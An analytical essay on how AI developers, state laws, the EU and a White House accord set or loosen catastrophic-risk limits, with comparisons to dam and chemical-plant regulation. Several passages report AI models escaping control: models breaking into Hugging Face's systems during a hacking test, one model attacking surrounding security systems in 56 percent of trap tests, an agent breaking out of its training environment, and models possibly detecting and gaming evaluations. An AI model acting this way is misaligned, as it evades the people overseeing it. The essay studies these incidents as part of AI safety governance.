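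The most important argument in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is that the world could become less safe if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

The world could be safer if a careful company keeps developing AI than if it stops, depending on how much safer the company is than its rivals and how much it influences them. Suppose three companies each pose a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from about 3 percent to about 2 percent. For the world to be safer if it continues, its research and example would have to cut each rival's risk by more than half, which is a lot to expect. But if the careful company's own risk is only 0.2 percent, it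 would have to cut each rival's risk by only a little more than a tenth. The argument for continuing is stronger if a pause would send the company's customers and engineers to less careful companies. A company that makes this argument therefore needs to show that its own models are much safer than its rivals', which it can't do with a policy that doesn't estimate risk.

Anthropic feared that competition would force it to choose between keeping the promise and keeping its place in the industry. It also admitted in February that this had not yet happened when it gave up the promise.

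### Competitor clauses

Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
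| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover the case that most worries people who study AI races, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The second commitment binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence that every serious rival has strong safeguards, so one careless company, or doubt about one, releases Anthropic. Suppose there are five such rivals and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is only 33 percent. The first commitment lasts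 only as long as Anthropic's lead. If the lead is three months and rivals keep advancing, a delay of about three months ends the obligation.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases. It added a statement saying so in April 2026, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The risk report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions, if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it themselves.

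In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could go down to 60 percent and still be more protective, while letting through 40 times as many attacks. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

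Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which work much like the other companies' thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic made the same reservation a year later. In September 2025, Google added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

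### Moving the threshold for AI research

Anthropic pays special attention to whether a model can speed up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

Under version 3.4, a company's models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, companies normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At double speed, they would make two years'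 progress in one, a gain of 81-fold.

The revision loosened the threshold by making this part of the test harder to meet. Anthropic now compares progress with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, as well as with the pace it would otherwise expect. If average progress in 2018–2024 was ninefold a year but the fastest stretch was twelvefold, the trigger would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. The new test of replacing researchers makes the threshold stricter, because it could apply even if progress had not sped up at all.

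The July revision also settled how to treat a case in which AI only prevents progress from slowing. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have slowed progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. The threshold has still not been crossed by this route, because the actual pace has not increased. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The rule is consistent with that purpose, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress in the field without triggering anything. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define.

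This definition determines when the first two competitor commitments apply. It also determines when Anthropic must have an outside expert review its risk report, though only if the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Crossing the threshold does not in itself require a pause.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, again loosening it in some respects and tightening it in others. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The weapons now need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that gives experts modest help with an extremely destructive weapon might have crossed the old threshold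 but not the new one.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By acting before it had proof, OpenAI applied a vague threshold cautiously.

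OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident in which other models it had built broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. On August 18 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had also begun to require a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

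On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. The company worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical as in August, so it had not moved the threshold while deciding whether Astra crossed it.

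The rating required safeguards, both during development and before release, against criminals using the model and against the model attacking systems on its own. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and added monitors that can stop it mid-task. The company also isolated its training systems more strictly. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. The large run restarted on August 28.

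In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it could release Astra. The figures it published show improvement but not how much risk remains. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that scan for abuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, should stop many of those attempts, but readers can't calculate how many.

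OpenAI also set traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result doesn't prove that its true rate is zero. With 100 tests, for instance, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. AI tests also have a weakness that pressure tests on chlorine tanks don't, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, as Anthropic warns. Good behavior in a trap may therefore not carry over to real work.

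The Astra episode is still some of the best evidence that a firm-set limit can hold under competition. OpenAI had a strong new model and close rivals, and its own framework led it to delay. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and decided when to resume. Its models had also just broken into another firm's computers, which would have given any company reason to slow down, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

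### A pause that no threshold required

Anthropic delayed pretraining one of its own models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive published on November 30, argues for new laws and describes voluntary steps towards them. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the work because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. Alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

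Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The six-week delay applies to training the next model, so it is separate from any decision about releasing existing models.

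Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would give up half of that lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over its research,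 the wait would, on the same model, delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, and Lifland is describing how much time it gains for everyone else. For example, a delay that sets the company back six weeks might give everyone else three more days. Better security and alignment could still make the delay worthwhile, since a model that is harder to steal is safer regardless of when it arrives.

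Critics doubt that voluntary steps like these are anywhere near enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no company can manage alone. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the industry as part of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them. He says job candidates who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice have often made rival companies more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but replies that leading the industry also makes every company develop AI faster, and that Anthropic's best practices still fall far short of what is needed. Anthropic could also set an example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

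The pause weakens the case Anthropic made in February for dropping its promise. The company had feared that it would lose too much influence if it stopped alone, yet nine months later it delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously object to the pause. A year-long pause might have a different effect.

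A company is also harder to hold to a voluntary pause than to one it has promised. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready, and could complain if training continued without them. In November, the people who raised the standard will also decide when Anthropic has met it.

### Which way the rules have moved

The table groups the main changes by what they allow or require, although a company may never use the extra freedom it has given itself.

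| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival's are too weak | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's are too weak | Looser |
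| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to guard against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional commitment to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic must publish regular risk reports | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of a risk report | Stricter |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its thresholds for AI research and new weapons | Neither |
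| July 2026 | Anthropic must show full risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of nearly all staff | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring of its most capable training runs | Stricter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts a 14-day wait | Stricter |

Where companies have loosened their rules, they have mostly changed what they must do when a model is too dangerous, while much of the tightening concerns what they must disclose or monitor. They now commit to telling the public more than they did in 2023, but they make fewer firm promises to stop. Disclosure can still restrain a company if somebody can act on it, but a risk report gives its readers no power to delay a model.

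The 2026 pauses do not fit this pattern. Both companies held back work even though their written commitments were weaker than Anthropic's had once been, so the text of a policy is a poor guide to what a company will do.

### Whether practice followed the text

OpenAI says the protections it used for customers at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not apply them to the model that escaped, which was running in an internal test. Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Engineers at a chemical plant would make the same mistake if they left out a shutdown system because they underestimated the chance of an accident.

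Nobody outside OpenAI could have found this gap by reading its framework. The company disclosed it after an accident that affected another firm. A similar gap that did no visible damage might never have become public, so the number of known failures is weak evidence of the total.

Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, the company hires an outside reviewer to assess whether it followed its main procedures, such as publishing a risk report on time. The reviewer does not judge whether the models were safe enough. Anthropic could therefore accept more risk each year and still pass every review, provided it wrote the reports and obtained the required approvals.

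## AI: limits set or proposed from outside the company

Governments now regulate the most capable AI models, but the main AI laws set no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe. California and New York require each company to publish its own limits and follow them. The European Union does much the same, but it can also order a company to withdraw a model that regulators find too dangerous. Some AI executives want companies to agree on a shared limit, and some researchers want a public body to set one.

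### Laws that leave the limit to the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains its capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them, and must comply with it.

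California's law defines a catastrophe as certain incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. HSE used almost the same number of deaths for British industrial sites but set a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, whereas California sets no maximum. A company could apparently accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an incident and still comply, as long as it published and followed its framework.

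Under SB 53, a company that loosens its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's permission. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own rules, misses a required report or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but can't reject a limit for being too lax. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it gave the state no way to object. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a strict framework contains more promises to break.

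*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, defends this approach. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be out of date, but waiting could leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Legislators can later use the resulting evidence to write better laws. This plan is reasonable if they do write those laws, but checking that a company kept to its limit doesn't show whether the limit was right. The report also concedes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. Contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, which suggests that few people can do this work.

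State legislators have twice tried to go further by banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's legislature passed such a ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to the law California had since enacted. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court could have used the word to find a company's limit too lax, much as British inspectors can argue about what is "grossly" disproportionate.

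New York's amended RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As under California's SB 53, the company chooses the risk limit. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too.

### Europe can order a model off the market

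The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

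Under the code, each company defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within the acceptable tiers with a safety margin. The company chooses the limit but has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require more safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times what California can seek for one violation.

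California and New York only make AI companies publish and follow their own limits, whereas the European Commission can act against a model even if its developer followed every internal rule. The Commission has no numerical risk limit to apply, so it would have to argue each case, as the FDA does. But the FDA keeps a drug off the market until the company has made its case, whereas an AI company can sell a model until the Commission intervenes. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and it may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use at work.

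### The White House accord

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below these thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks companies to adopt:

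- controls on each model during training and deployment, including controls to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Three of these layers check the one below, and none concerns how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company had chosen to accept a large risk. The accord is narrower than the Seoul promises on acceptable risk, although it goes further on independent checking.

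The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers also contains no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. They also note that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

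The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows either reading, since it suggests only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

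Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on technology and society, told reporters that reducing the risk would require regulation, a change in how companies compete, and strong legal liability. Liability could restrain companies without anyone setting a limit in advance, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

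But liability is weakest for the worst accidents. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. According to Basu, Anthropic's plans for selling shares set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Even a company worth that much could pay for only about a fifth of the harm, so its shareholders would bear little more than a fifth of the risk they took.

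### A shared limit measured by text prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all leading developers commit to the same limits. The shared measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

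A language model is first trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of L means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−L.

| Stage | Loss on OpenAI's internal code | Typical probability given to the correct token |
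|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example Pachocki gives is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The limit would be a capability threshold defined by a number instead of a description. This has some appeal because engineers can measure loss early in training and can't easily argue about what the number means, as they can with a phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems". But nobody knows how dangerous a model with a loss of 0.70 would be, and Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear at that level.

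In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. The second company would seem much closer to the limit although its model is no better. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but someone would have to keep that text secret from all of them, since a model trained on it would score too well. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, which leaves room for such corrections.

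Anthropic's reply, by its cofounder Jared Kaplan, raised a more basic problem, which is that models with similar loss can differ in capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers, and a cap on loss would have missed it. Kaplan also argues that a cap would push companies towards more of this later training, which "may be a more dangerous path".

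Regulators often face this problem when they limit one source of risk. A second limit on the later training would make it less serious, but that limit would need its own measure, and the proposal would lose its original simplicity. Either company might also prefer a measure that makes its rival look closer to the limit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Kaplan's post at least suggests putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Brockman do explain that the limit has to be shared so that no company loses customers by stopping. In September, after an AI agent broke out of its training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which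 Altman and Brockman say came "at a real competitive cost".

The plan would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. This could be justified in the same way as the FDA's decision to drop its caps for diabetes drugs after years of trial results. But the companies would judge whether safety had improved enough, and all of them would earn more if they decided it had.

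### Bills and principles for a federal law

The United States has no federal law that limits the risk from AI models. Trump opposes one, and Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse. Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws, and doing so could remove even the duty to publish a framework.

A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the federal government some control over whether a company can release a model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, with a fine of at least $1 million per day for violations. The bill would also have the department study the risks and propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, but it does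 not set an acceptable level of risk.

In the essay that announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation. He says the law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. It should set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern how fast the most capable models advance. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps, but the accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, who could see much less than an embedded one.

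Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would improve the estimates of risk and the checks on them. Speed limits would give people more time to notice and respond to problems. A law could require all of these measures without setting an acceptable level of risk, and Amodei's essay doesn't set one either. He argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but doesn't give a number. An executive who wants to release a product might consider a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year very small, but it is ten times the chance of failure that the Bureau of Reclamation allows for a dam.

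### The case for a societal target

To set a societal target, someone would have to state the acceptable level of risk publicly, as a number. The target would apply to every company, so none could gain an advantage by accepting more risk than its rivals. It would also cover what capability thresholds leave out, such as how many criminals are likely to misuse a model and how many of them the safeguards will stop. People could compare the number with those for reactors, dams and chemical plants, and object if the government let AI companies impose a much greater risk.

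Without records of past AI catastrophes, estimates of the risk are very unreliable. If two competent teams put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between them, and whether the system meets the limit depends on which team the regulator believes.

The company would prefer a lower estimate, and it could often produce one by changing a single assumption. Suppose its staff estimate a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, assuming that the safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks. Raising that figure to 99.8 percent cuts successful attacks by a factor of five, and the estimate then meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. A test of a few hundred attacks could not reliably distinguish the two figures. The Dutch government faced a similar problem with chemical plants and responded by prescribing the method and software for estimating risk. No method for AI is good enough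 to prescribe, but a regulator could at least have someone other than the company make the estimate.

It is also unclear how to count AI's benefits. Suppose AI prevents 10,000 deaths a year by improving medicine, and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. That risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so on average AI prevents ten times as many deaths as it causes. A regulator that weighed benefit against risk, as the FDA does, might approve it, but one that considered only the risk would not. The FDA's approach suits AI less well than drugs, because patients choose to take a drug and receive its benefits, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the technology.

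Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use a risk target mainly to set their capability thresholds. Even used that way, a target would improve on frameworks that name no acceptable risk. If a regulator required a given catastrophe to be less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would have to explain how its thresholds and safeguards achieved that, and outsiders could challenge each step of that explanation.

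### What the dam guideline would allow

The simplest way to set a numerical limit on AI risk is to borrow one from another field. Reclamation's guideline allows each dam 0.001 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by a million gives a permitted chance of 1 in a billion a year for an AI accident that kills a million people. Limits borrowed from other regulators give very different results.

| Existing limit | How it extends to an accident that kills a million people | Permitted yearly chance |
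|---|---|---|
| Former Dutch guide value for chemical plants | 0.001/N² | 1 in a million billion |
| Reclamation's guideline for expected deaths | 0.001/N | 1 in a billion |
| HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths | Falls in proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| Reclamation's strictest limit on the chance of dam failure | Does not fall further | 1 in a million |
| NRC's goal of 1 in 2 million for a neighbor's risk of accidental death | Victims spread evenly over 8 billion people | 1 in 250 |

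The last row is so lenient because, in an accident that kills a million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's chance of dying is only 1 in 8,000. The NRC designed its goal for people who live near a reactor, but an AI model could endanger people anywhere. A limit on individual risk therefore does almost nothing to prevent catastrophes whose deaths are spread across the world.

The figure of 1 in a billion is also questionable, because Reclamation does not apply its own guideline that far. Its limit on the chance of failure never falls below 1 in a million. The same limit would let AI developers impose a risk a thousand times greater than the simple calculation allows.

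Another difficulty is that the guideline applies to each dam separately. Reclamation has 360 higher-hazard dams and dikes, so if each posed the most risk the guideline allows, together they would cause an average of 0.36 deaths a year. A government that allowed the whole AI industry the same total would permit an accident killing a million people about once in 2.8 million years. If it applied the per-dam limit to each model instead, 50 models could together pose a 1 in 20 million chance of such an accident each year, and a company could raise its total limit by releasing more models. A flaw that many AI models share could also cause many failures at once, whereas dams mostly fail one at a time.

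No present method could show that an AI model meets a risk limit of 1 in a billion per year. Showing this from its operating record with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion years without an accident. Aircraft makers face a similar figure, but per flight-hour. Airliners together fly tens of millions of hours a year, so accidents will eventually reveal a design that far exceeds the limit. Engineers can also test an aircraft's parts separately.

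An AI company could try to reach the figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards, as chemical engineers do. Three safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 would all fail together one time in a billion if they were independent. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one cause, such as a stolen copy of the model, defeats all three, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 10,000.

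The calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in 2010 about physics experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If an argument that a model is safe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the limit, however small the calculated risk.

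It may be possible to show that a company has missed a risk target even if nobody could prove that the company had met it. If the developer's own staff put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 500, the model fails every limit in the table except the one taken from the NRC, and better methods are unlikely to bring the estimate within the others. A target would therefore be most useful where the danger is greatest, provided staff could report such an estimate without risking their careers.

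### What level of risk people would accept

A target adopted for the public ought to reflect the risk the public would accept, but the best-known surveys on AI don't measure that. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one version of a question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, 500 times Reclamation's strictest limit for a dam. But these answers are estimates of the risk, and a researcher who answered 5 percent may find that level unacceptable.

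A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This shows that many people want a condition on development, but not what level of safety would satisfy them. "Proven safe" could mean no risk at all to one person and as safe as flying to another. Polls that ask only how worried people are give even less evidence of what limit they want, because a person can worry about a risk and still accept it for the benefits.

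To inform a target, a survey would need to state the harm, the period and what people would give up. It might ask whether respondents would wait five more years for a new generation of medicines if that cut the yearly chance of an accident killing a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. By varying the delay and the risk, researchers could work out how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk. The answers would still need careful interpretation, since few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. HSE avoided this problem by inferring what people accept from everyday risks such as electricity. That approach works poorly for AI, because people who use a chatbot have not agreed to the risk of a catastrophe or to the risk that other people's use creates.

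## Theory: why limits loosen when firms compete

Any limit on AI risk would face the same pressures that have loosened limits in older industries. Safety researchers mostly see loosening as a drift that nobody decides on, while economists see it as a choice that makes sense for each firm if its rivals might do the same. A fine can change a firm's choice, but it does little about a drift that managers haven't noticed.

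### Work drifts toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people at work as moving within a space with three edges. The firm goes out of business beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers move away from the first edge by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to lead toward the third edge. Competition increases the pressure to cut costs because cheaper rivals bring a firm closer to going out of business.

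People can drift a long way without noticing, because a hazardous plant usually has several safeguards. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year, and three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. The plant should have an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the maintenance department lets one safeguard lapse, the rate rises to once in 100 years. If the operators then switch off another, it rises to once in 10 years, but a manager who stays for five years still has a 59 percent chance of seeing no accident. This can happen without either department knowing what the other has done. Rasmussen describes this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry accident, where people in different parts of a shipping company each tried to keep costs down and together created the conditions for the disaster.

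Rasmussen's theory predicts that safeguards will decay wherever cost pressure dominates, that people will use up any extra safety margin, and that a safety campaign will work only while it lasts. Rasmussen would rather show people where the boundary is. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a wide margin that erodes unpredictably.

Almost any accident can look like drift afterwards, because investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen says that workers practically never follow rules to the letter. A fair test would need records from plants that had no accident. If overdue inspections and disabled alarms were no more common after ten years of cost-cutting than before it, the theory would be wrong. The link to competition is also weaker than Rasmussen suggests. He blames competitive pressure for a group of accidents that includes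 Chernobyl, but that reactor belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals.

### How damage becomes normal

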